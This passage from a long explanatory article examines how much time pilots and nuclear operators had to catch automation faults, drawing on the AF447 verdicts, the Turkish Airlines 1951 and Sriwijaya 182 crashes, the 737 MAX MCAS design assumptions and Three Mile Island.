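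The BEA's 41 recommendations include training pilots to handle surprise, practising stalls at high altitude, and reviewing whether aircraft should have an angle-of-attack display. The BEA also asked regulators to examine the flight director's behaviour during a stall, the need for a visual stall warning, and the 60-knot cut-off. In the summer of 2009, Air France introduced extra simulator sessions on flying at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings.

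### How much time the crew had

The aircraft crashed four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew had much less time than that to save it. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection, and the BEA thinks recovery was probably already impossible when the captain returned at 97 seconds. An ordinary crew therefore had at most about a minute and a half to save the aircraft, which is still far more time than any of the drivers described above had. According to the report, pilots are expected to respond to a stall warning within a few seconds.

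The initial failure left the crew even more time to respond. In a simulation of the first 49 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled, but its pitch and altitude changed little. A pilot who gently levelled the wings and left the pitch unchanged would have had time to find the procedure. A driver whose autopilot disconnects while the car is heading for an obstacle cannot hold course and look for a procedure.

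The BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, and all of them regained the autopilot. None appears to have applied the airspeed procedure. The flights recovered because the crews made moderate inputs and the probes cleared. The sample includes only flights for which airlines could supply enough data.

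The claim that pilots have time to respond holds for the loss of airspeed information, but it soon stopped holding once the crew's response destabilised the aircraft. From then on, the pilot's own inputs determined how much time remained, whereas in the Ford crashes it depended mostly on the distance to a stopped car. Each second with the nose high increased the correction he needed to make. A captain resting outside the cockpit could provide little backup in that time.

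### Dividing the blame

The BEA's investigators thought another crew would likely also have been surprised, failed to use the procedure and disregarded the first brief stall warnings. Their evidence does not support the same conclusion about the long climb, since the 13 earlier crews did not stall their aircraft.

That comparison supports both sides of the legal dispute. Airbus and Air France could argue that other pilots had survived the same failure, while their accusers could point out that crews had repeatedly failed to use the procedure the companies relied on. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this type of probe, and Air France had modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. The new probes might not have prevented the accident, since Europe's regulator later restricted them to one of an aircraft's three probe positions.

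In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026). The prosecutors had argued for acquittal, as Millennium Post's *Airbus and Air France face verdict over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports, but they then appealed.

On May 21, 2026, the Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. The appeals court faulted Airbus for underestimating the danger of probe failures and not informing airlines properly. It also found that crews had too little preparation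 for high-altitude stalls, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*.

If "solely" means that the pilots' actions played no part in causing the crash, it is hard to reconcile with the technical findings. It is easier to defend as a judgement about who should answer for those actions, because the companies had warnings from earlier flights that the co-pilots had never experienced. France's main pilots' union welcomed the verdict and said it would be unacceptable to blame the pilots alone, according to WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*.

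## Turkish Airlines 1951 and Sriwijaya Air 182: thrust faults the crews did not notice

Two Boeing 737 crashes are aviation's closest counterparts to the silent failures in the driving experiments. One aircraft was approaching Amsterdam in February 2009, and the other was climbing away from Jakarta in January 2021. On both, the automation stayed on and set the wrong thrust for more than 80 seconds before any warning sounded. The crew of flight 447, by contrast, heard an alert the moment their automation disconnected.

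On a 737, the autothrottle moves the two thrust levers, which sit between the pilots, usually to hold a set speed. The pilots can check it by looking at the levers, the engine readings, the airspeed scale, and a short label on the main display that names the current mode. All of these are silent, so a pilot who is busy with something else can easily miss a fault.

### Idle thrust on the way to the runway

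Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was carrying 135 people. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, was instructing a first officer on his 17th supervised airline flight. The first officer was flying, and a third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the loss of thrust to the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. It gave a height of −8 feet, and investigators never found out why. The altimeter did not flag the reading as an error, so the autothrottle kept using it instead of switching to the working right-hand altimeter.

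The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare" that moves the levers to idle just before touchdown. It engages when:

- the radio height is below 27 feet;
- the flaps, which extend from the wings for slow flight, are out by more than 12.5 degrees;
- the autothrottle is controlling speed;
- the autopilot is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

At 2,000 feet, only the last condition was missing. The crew then set the autopilot to descend at a fixed rate, and the thrust levers moved to idle.

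| Seconds after thrust went to idle (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft starts down from 2,000 feet at 168 knots; the mode label reads "RETARD" |
| 13 | The observer remarks on a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agrees |
| 23 | The aircraft reaches the glide path, the correct line of descent to the runway |
| 47 | The crew extends the flaps fully, then selects a landing speed of 144 knots |
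| 54 | The captain starts the landing checklist |
| 60 | Speed falls below 144 knots at 750 feet |
| 84 | The stall warning shakes the control columns at 460 feet and 107 knots |
| 85 | The first officer pushes the levers about halfway forward; the captain takes over; the autothrottle pulls the levers back to idle |
| 87 | One of the pilots disconnects the autothrottle, with the levers still at idle |
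| 93 | The pilots select full thrust, but the aircraft has already stalled, with about 350 feet left |
| 99 | The flight recorder stops |

The aircraft hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

According to the Dutch Safety Board, a correct response at the start of the stall warning would have saved the flight. Nine seconds later it was too late, so the crew had between 24 and 33 seconds to respond, counting from when the speed fell below the selected value. Counting from when thrust went to idle adds about a minute, but idle thrust looked normal at that point.

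The first officer responded to the stall warning almost at once. The captain's takeover probably interrupted him, and in this mode the autothrottle pulls the thrust levers back whenever a pilot stops pushing them. The engines also needed almost four seconds to reach full thrust. The rules did not require pilots to practise stall recovery in recurrent training, and the captain had not done so for many years.

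### Why three pilots missed the falling speed

The crew had several cues:

- **The faulty altimeter.** The captain's display showed −8 feet, and false landing-gear warnings sounded several times. The crew noticed the altimeter problem, but the pilots' manuals did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter.
- **The mode label.** "RETARD" appears for two different modes, and in the other one the autothrottle would have gone on to protect the aircraft's speed.
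- **The levers at idle.** Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time. Idle thrust was what the crew wanted.
- **The airspeed scale.** The speed fell below 144 knots during the landing checklist. At 126 knots the frame around the reading changed colour and started to flash, but without a sound.
- **The rising nose.** The artificial horizon showed it, but the pilots were still busy with the checklist.

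Part of the observer's job was to catch what the other two missed. But in the last half-minute he was relaying a message that the cabin was ready and then, on the captain's instruction, telling the cabin crew to prepare for landing.

In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) argued that the crew had to notice something that did not happen. The aircraft behaved as they expected for about 70 seconds. After that, the only signs of trouble were that it did not stop slowing down and the mode label did not change. People are poor at detecting the absence of an event, especially an absence they have no reason to expect. Dekker also thought the crew may have believed they had dealt with the altimeter fault, because they were using the right-hand autopilot, which has its own altimeter.

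The Dutch Safety Board put more weight on the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch. It also cited an airline rule that requires pilots in poor visibility to abandon a landing if they have not finished preparing for it by 1,000 feet. This crew passed that height at least 37 seconds before the stall warning and continued. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that they were rushing, since only the final flap setting and the checklist remained. His account better explains why experienced pilots missed the problem. But pilots can follow the rule without recognising a fault, and doing so would probably have prevented the crash.

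### A stuck lever over the Java Sea

Sriwijaya Air flight 182 crashed less than five minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. The captain, who was flying, had about 17,900 flying hours and the first officer had about 5,100, according to the preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2021) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator.

As the aircraft climbed through 8,100 feet, the autothrottle began to reduce thrust. The left lever moved back, but friction in the mechanism held the right one where it was. The autothrottle kept pulling the left lever back to reach the required total thrust. The right engine was now producing more thrust than the left, which pushed the nose to the left and made the aircraft tend to roll left.

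The autopilot, which was turning right to avoid bad weather, countered this with the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll. The timeline below combines extracts from KNKT's final report in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* with engine readings from a summary, *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*. The right engine's speed stayed at about 92% until near the end.

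| Seconds after the levers began to separate | Left engine speed | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 20° right | The left lever starts to move back |
| 39 | 82% | 15° right | The aircraft passes 9,800 feet |
| 60 | 68% | 15° right | A thrust monitor should disconnect the autothrottle but does not |
| 68 | 59% | Level | The right turn ends 29° short of the selected heading |
| 74 | 49% | 7° left | The first officer makes a routine altimeter call |
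| 83 | 35% | 37° left | A "bank angle" alert sounds near 10,700 feet |
| 85 | | Soon beyond 45° left | The captain disconnects the autopilot and turns the control wheel left for four seconds |
| 90 | | | The autothrottle disconnects, with the left lever at idle |
| About 100 | | | The crew pulls the right lever back to idle |
| 108 | | | The flight recorder stops |

The captain's first action made the roll worse. Investigators think he may have believed the aircraft was banking too far to the right, because he had set a right turn and the autopilot was holding the wheel to the right. He may also have been looking at the altitude selector when the alert sounded, since a controller had just cleared the flight to climb higher. The evidence for what he was thinking is thin. His voice was not recorded, which made it difficult for investigators to reconstruct events in the cockpit, according to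 Reuters' *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*.

The crew could probably still have recovered the aircraft when the alert sounded. In March 2020 the same aircraft, with the same captain, had rolled 41 degrees to the left after its thrust levers separated in a similar way, and the crew recovered by matching the levers again. The crew of flight 182 therefore probably lost the chance to recover within a few seconds of the alert, as the captain steered the wrong way and the nose dropped. The aircraft then fell 10,700 feet in about 23 seconds.

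### What the Sriwijaya pilots could have seen

Before the alert, the crew could have noticed the separated levers, the different engine readings and the changing bank on their main displays. After 39 seconds, the engine speeds differed by about 10 percentage points. But pilots do not normally need to adjust thrust in that part of a climb, so the crew had little reason to look at the levers. According to FlightGlobal, pilots in KNKT's simulations in Jakarta and Las Vegas did not notice that the levers had separated until they saw the engine readings.

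The bank should have been easier to spot. In the 17 seconds between two routine calls by the first officer, the aircraft stopped turning right and began to roll left. Investigators could not establish what the pilots were doing then, but concluded that the crew had time to check the flight path. Pilots in the Jakarta simulation noticed the deviation in time, though people in an accident simulation are likely to be looking for trouble. Cloud may have hidden the horizon from the real crew.

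The control wheel normally returns to the centre once a turn is established, so a wheel that stayed to the right was a sign of trouble. But to a pilot who expected a right turn, it could seem to confirm that the aircraft was turning right. KNKT called this confirmation bias and suggested that the pilots' trust in the automation had also reduced their monitoring. Both explanations fit the recorded data, but neither can be confirmed.

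### How one automatic system can hide another's fault

In both aircraft, the autopilot compensated for a fault elsewhere. The Sriwijaya autopilot worked directly against the uneven thrust. Suppose that *D* is the strength of the unwanted roll and *L* is the most that the autopilot can oppose. The part that remains to move the aircraft is then:

- zero, while *D* is no greater than *L*;
- *D* − *L*, once *D* exceeds *L*;
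- *D*, as soon as someone disconnects the autopilot.

The recorded aileron angle had reached the autopilot's limit by about 60 seconds. The aircraft had stayed in a right bank until then, but in the next 23 seconds it rolled from 15 degrees right to 37 degrees left. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, he removed all of its opposition to the roll at once, just before he turned the wheel the wrong way. FlightGlobal describes an earlier upset in which a control input also cut off the autopilot's correction and the roll then accelerated rapidly.

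At Amsterdam, the autopilot could not replace the missing thrust. It kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose as the speed fell, so the flight path looked normal while the wings came close to stalling. By the lift equation given for flight 447, carrying the same weight at 107 knots instead of 144 requires about 1.8 times the lift coefficient, or (144/107)².

The same altimeter fault was easier to notice when idle thrust was unusual for that stage of the approach. The Dutch Safety Board found two similar incidents on the same aircraft in the two days before the crash, and later learned of four others. All six crews intervened and landed safely. In the four other incidents, the aircraft was already on the glide path in a stable approach, where a sudden drop to idle thrust is abnormal. But some of those four crews may have known about the Amsterdam crash, and incidents that end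 safely are less likely to reach investigators.

A fault that shows at once solves only the problem of noticing it. The pilots of flight 447 knew immediately that their autopilot had disconnected, but they still misread what followed. Compensation also has a benefit, because the Sriwijaya autopilot kept the aircraft under control for about a minute. If the crew had known about the fault, they could have disconnected the autothrottle and evened out the thrust, using the stiff lever or the free one. The danger came from compensation without a clear sign that the autopilot was nearing its limit. (The China Airlines 747 had a similar problem, but had enough height to recover late.)

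### Safeguards that relied on a pilot or a sensor

Boeing had known about both kinds of fault. In 2004 it reviewed two incidents in which a false radio height sent the autothrottle into its landing mode, and concluded that pilots had enough warning to intervene in time. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes 737 Autothrottle AD*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new or upgraded autothrottle computers for about 500 aircraft after the Amsterdam crash. The change was meant to stop a single undetected altimeter error from cutting thrust early. The Dutch Safety Board also asked Boeing and regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning.

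Regulators had already stopped relying on pilots alone to deal with separating thrust levers. Boeing gave airlines a procedure for the problem in 1994. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (2000) accepts that the procedure would work if crews followed it, but notes that they may not recognise a fault that develops slowly. In eight reported incidents the pilots had intervened late, and in six of them the aircraft had banked more than 30 degrees. The FAA therefore ordered new autothrottle computers with the thrust monitor that should have protected flight 182.

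That monitor disconnects the autothrottle when the engines' thrust differs too much, but only if the spoilers have also moved by at least 2.5 degrees. The flight recorder did not log the spoilers' position, but Boeing calculated that they had moved about 3.7 degrees at 60 seconds. The autothrottle still stayed on for another 30 seconds, with no indication that the monitor had failed. The investigators think the computer probably received too low a spoiler reading, for reasons they could not determine.

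The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2022) requires repeated tests because the computer may not detect a failed spoiler sensor. Another FAA directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), addresses a different weakness on two related models, whose spoilers might not move far enough to activate the monitor even within normal rigging tolerances.

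The airline also had many chances to find the stuck lever. The maintenance log contained 65 reports of autothrottle problems since 2013, but mechanics often cleaned the electrical connectors, ran a built-in test and signed off the defect when the test found no fault. They never examined the whole mechanical linkage. The levers behaved abnormally on seven flights in the year before the crash, and FlightGlobal reports that the pilots logged none of these events. Most of the pilots later said they did not remember them.

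The New Daily's *Faulty throttle, poor pilot monitoring led to Indonesian plane crash* (2022) points out that airlines may fly a 737 without a working autothrottle because pilots can set thrust by hand. Leaving the autothrottle off until mechanics had traced the fault would have stopped it from pulling the left lever back. Pilots might also have noticed the friction more easily, since two had already reported that the right lever was hard to move.

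## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified assumption about how fast pilots react

After the 2004 incidents, Boeing had trusted pilots to notice a false loss of thrust in time. On the 737 MAX, it relied on them to counter an unwanted movement of the tail, and this time it assumed a specific reaction time in seconds. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor made an automatic function push the nose down repeatedly. The fault also set off several alerts, none of which identified that function.

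### What MCAS did

The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser, the main surface of the tail. The stabiliser's angle sets the pitch the aircraft tends to hold. Pilots adjust this angle, or "trim" the aircraft, with electric switches on their control wheels. For quicker corrections they push or pull the control column, which moves the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the stabiliser.

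The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it operated when:

- the autopilot was off;
- the flaps were fully retracted;
- the angle of attack, as measured by one sensor, exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.

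The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare them. Once active, it moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The first activation on flight 610 lasted about ten seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units, where one unit is one degree. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. A sensor stuck at a false high reading could therefore keep triggering MCAS indefinitely.

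Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns and extended it to low speeds in 2016. Boeing's pilots tried the revised version in a simulator and left the hazard rating unchanged, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, found no documented safety analysis of the revised software.

### Where the four seconds came from

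JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the assumed response time to FAA guidance for test flights. When test pilots simulate a failure, they must wait before correcting it, to allow for the slower reactions of an ordinary crew. The guidance often assumes one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to treat this delay as a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. For MCAS, that gives:

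stabiliser movement = 0.27 × (1 + 3) = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of that size. A separate test of how the aircraft handled when out of trim used only 0.6 degrees, the amount the pilots' switches would produce in three seconds. MCAS was faster and would have produced 0.81 degrees in the same time.

JATR found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second figure goes back at least to a 1968 circular, from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times, even for failures the pilots were expecting.

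Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment also assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise an unwanted control input and could counter it with normal control movements, without a special procedure;
- this would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls;
- they would follow the emergency steps they had memorised in training.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations on flight controls, and the third came from the agency's flight test guide. Based on them, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing also concluded that several activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. JATR noted that Boeing's instructions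 called for eliminating a hazard through design, or adding warnings, before relying on pilots.

The House Transportation Committee's report on the MAX cites a Boeing test pilot's 10-second "catastrophic" MCAS test scenario. Both accident crews later took at least 10 seconds to trim against the first activation.

### Lion Air flight 610

The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. Messages showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a light indicated a fault in the system that controls how heavy the column feels. At one point, the minimum and maximum speed markings on the captain's display met, so the display showed no safe speed between them.

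KNKT's final report on the accident gives this sequence:

| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:57 | The captain asks for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed; the first officer does not respond |
| 1:53 | The flaps finish retracting, and the first nose-down trim begins |
| 2:01 | The captain orders the flaps out again |
| 2:04 | The crew begins to trim nose-up |
| 3:51 | The first officer says he cannot find the airspeed checklist |
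| 4:37 | He starts reading it |
| 4:47 | The flaps are fully retracted again, and MCAS resumes |
| 4:47 to 10:02 | MCAS activates 21 times, and the crew trims against it each time |
| 10:08 | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 10:20 | MCAS trims nose-down for eight seconds; the first officer then trims nose-up for one |
| 10:47 | MCAS trims nose-down for another eight seconds |
| 11:03 | MCAS activates again; the first officer is pulling with a force of 93 pounds |
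| 11:14 | The flight recorder stops |

The crew started trimming against the first activation 11 seconds after it began. By then the stabiliser had moved more than twice as far as the four-second calculation allowed. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS for over two minutes, but the pilots could not have known this, because their manuals did not mention the system. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of retracting the flaps when they did so again.

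Over the next 21 activations, the median delay in KNKT's timeline between the start of an activation and the crew's interruption was four seconds, the same as the assumed response time. For five minutes the captain trimmed quickly enough to keep the aircraft near 5,000 feet. But he never treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, which pilots were meant to stop by using a pair of cut-out switches to disconnect the electric trim. He requested the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which matched several of the alerts but did not stop MCAS.

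The captain's corrections may also have made the danger less obvious to the first officer, who was reading the checklist and answering controllers. Air traffic control gave the flight five new headings in just over two minutes while he read. KNKT's timeline does not record the captain explaining, when he handed over control, how much trim he had been using. In his last minute at the controls, the first officer applied about ten seconds of nose-up trim against more than 20 seconds of nose-down trim.

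The plane crashed more than nine minutes after the first activation, so lack of time does not explain why the crew never used the cut-out switches. They noticed that something was wrong and countered its effects, but did not diagnose the cause.

### The crew that found the remedy

A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the night before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. After several automatic inputs, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

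A third pilot, travelling as a passenger on the flight deck, helped the crew resolve the problem, according to The Independent. FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware* reports that the crew also knew mechanics had just replaced the angle-of-attack sensor, and that KNKT thinks this knowledge may have helped them. Even so, the NTSB found that their response did not match Boeing's assumptions either.

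The captain continued to Jakarta with his control column still shaking, a decision KNKT called "highly unusual". He reported the speed and altitude disagreements and the warning light, but not the shaking or the use of the cut-out switches. Mechanics flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the earlier problems in the next crew's briefing.

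An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have directed the mechanics to the cause. Boeing intended every MAX to have this alert, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and decided that it did not affect safety.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second crew had guidance that the first lacked. In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA told pilots to follow the existing runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the trim cut off for the rest of the flight.

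Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. The captain's column shook, and the speed on his display fell from 170 to 156 knots. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the flight director bar dropped to 10 degrees below the horizon. The first officer's instruments were correct. The NTSB states that the speed and altitude disagreement alerts occurred on this flight too. SKYbrary is more cautious because that conclusion rests on Boeing's calculations and because nothing on the cockpit recording indicates that either pilot saw the alerts.

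The first automatic input lasted nine seconds. The captain started to trim against it about three seconds after it ended, roughly 12 seconds after it began, and corrected only part of it. He fully countered the second input, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cut-out switches and used them.

They had now taken the step that saved the earlier Lion Air flight, but the stabiliser was still too far nose-down. They had to keep pulling back to stay level, and with the electric trim off, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. According to JATR, this wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. MAX training did not specifically cover this, and Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force.

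About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches, which suggests the crew had turned the trim back on. Five seconds later, another automatic input began and the aircraft pitched down. Restoring the trim electrically before cutting it off might have prevented this. JATR asked the FAA to make sure the procedure emphasized that step enough, and to allow for crews who cut off the trim too soon.

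### What the simulator test left out

Boeing had tested how pilots responded to a trim problem on its own, by making the stabiliser in an engineering simulator move as MCAS would move it. The pilots could recognise the problem from the turning trim wheel, the increasingly heavy column and the dropping nose. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in a real aircraft, so the pilots did not also have to interpret a shaking column and conflicting speeds and altitudes.

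The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It compared the two accidents with Air France 447, in which the pilots also received no message identifying the cause. The FAA's guidance was partly responsible for Boeing's oversight, because it let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly without clearly explaining how to account for multiple alerts.

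The test also does not seem to have reflected how MCAS behaved over time. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down input as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and resumed several seconds later, so a captain could reasonably have thought his corrections were working.

Other checks might have exposed the problem. JATR found that nobody had selected MCAS for a human-factors evaluation. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual in early 2016, around the time of the low-speed extension. As a result, the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know enough about the system.

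### How far the pilots and mechanics were responsible

Boeing's best defence is that the runaway stabiliser procedure already existed, worked on the earlier Lion Air flight and did not require pilots to know what MCAS was. On flight 610, using the cut-out switches while the aircraft was properly trimmed would probably have ended the emergency.

The pilots' training records give this argument some support. The captain had passed all his checks, though assessors had asked him to improve his teamwork. KNKT lists repeated concerns about the first officer, including difficulty flying by hand in 2016 and a misunderstanding of stall recovery in 2017. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators listed inadequate pilot training as one of the major contributors.

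Maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air crash. A Florida company had repaired the replacement sensor, which had a 21-degree error when mechanics fitted it in Denpasar. The installation test should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the readings. He later gave investigators photographs, but one showed a time before the sensor had arrived and others came from a different aircraft. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) describes nine contributing factors in the final report, and describes Boeing as the catalyst but not the only cause.

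These failings help explain why this aircraft crashed on this flight, but they are a weak defence of the assumption. A safety assessment has to cover the pilots and mechanics that airlines employ, and JATR found that Boeing's test pilots were not representative of airline pilots. The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches and still lost control. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes KNKT as saying the assumptions followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". Boeing could therefore have complied with the guidance and still produced an unsafe design.

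### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the column. With these limits, a single false reading no longer leaves the aircraft dependent on a four-second response. The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement alert, revised checklists and simulator training. Europe's regulator extended its review to the entire flight control system and to human factors, according to the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

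The general assumption about pilots has been slower to change. In 2019, JATR recommended that the FAA base recognition and reaction times on scientific studies, and that manufacturers justify the times they assume for each failure, taking into account all the alerts it triggers. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including calls for validated methods of testing such assumptions and for displays that help pilots decide which problem to deal with first.

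Congress acted on alerts before the FAA revised its broader safety rules. A December 2020 law barred the FAA, starting two years later, from approving new airliners that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022, Congress exempted the MAX variants still awaiting approval, but required the MAX to have an additional check on the angle of attack and a way to silence a false stall warning. In August 2024, the FAA updated its rules on system safety assessments, which JATR had urged it to do quickly. The update changed how manufacturers analyse failures but did not set a new response time for pilots.

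## Three Mile Island: more than two hours with an open valve

On March 28, 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania went more than two hours without realising that a valve they thought was closed was open, and the core of the plant's second reactor partly melted. They had much longer to find the problem than the crews of the two 737 MAXs, who had minutes to work out what was moving the tail. The operators were alert and busy throughout, but much of the damage happened because they cut back an automatic cooling system that was working properly.

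A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident and reported that October. The clock times and flow rates below come from its report unless otherwise noted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a shorter account in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The NRC found that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The average dose to people living nearby was about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

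### How a pressurised-water reactor works

In a pressurised-water reactor, the nuclear fuel heats water in a sealed loop, the primary system, at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. Pumps push this water through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, attached to the primary system, normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half, and operators control the pressure by heating or cooling the steam. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat, so the core needs cooling for days afterwards.

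### From the lost feedwater to the closed valve

| Time since the feedwater pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (just after 4:00 a.m.) | The pumps supplying the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down |
| 3 seconds | Pressure rises in the primary system, and the relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | Pressure has fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
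| 14 seconds | An operator sees that the emergency feedwater pumps are running |
| 2 minutes | Emergency cooling starts automatically |
| About 4½ minutes | The operators stop one emergency cooling pump and cut back the flow from the other |
| 8 minutes | The operators find that valves are blocking the emergency feedwater, and open them |
| 11 minutes | An alarm signals high water in the sump of the reactor building |
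| 1 hour 14 minutes | The operators stop two of the four reactor coolant pumps, which are shaking |
| 1 hour 41 minutes | They stop the other two |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | They close a second valve in line with the relief valve, which stops the leak |

The blocked emergency feedwater was a separate fault. Someone had closed the valves for maintenance two days earlier, according to the Ohio University review of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. The review argues that the operators could not reasonably have known about any of the failures in the first 13 seconds. That is too generous here, because the other light was visible and nobody has explained why they missed it. The Kemeny Commission thought the eight minutes without feedwater made no significant difference to the outcome, although dealing with the problem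 distracted the crew.

### A light that showed only the command

The relief valve had stuck open, and a light on the control panel made this malfunction worse than a silent failure because it gave the operators a reason to believe that nothing was wrong. The light depended on the electrical signal to the valve, not on the valve's actual position. When the signal to open ended, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

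The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the vessel that held the core. The NRC explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so designers had seen no need for one. Operators judged the amount of water from the level in the pressuriser, assuming that the core was covered if the pressuriser had enough water.

That assumption failed when the relief valve was open. As the pressure fell, some of the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so it pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, towards the open valve. The level in the pressuriser rose while the system as a whole lost water.

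### Overriding automation that was working

The emergency system pumped in about 1,000 gallons a minute, and the operators saw the pressuriser filling. They had learned not to let it fill completely, because without a cushion of steam, nothing absorbs the shock when a valve moves or a pump starts, and pipes can break. One operator later told the commission that the rising level had convinced him the system was injecting too much water. The crew cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

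A rough water balance shows how much this mattered:

change in water per minute = water injected − water lost

The commission estimated that about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 gallons a minute, escaped in the first 100 minutes through the relief valve and a drain line that normally removes excess water. Full injection would have added roughly 680 gallons a minute more than the system was losing. At the reduced flow, the system lost at least 220 gallons a minute more than it gained. These figures are approximate because the losses varied with pressure, but the margin at full injection was wide. The commission concluded that if the crew had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident.

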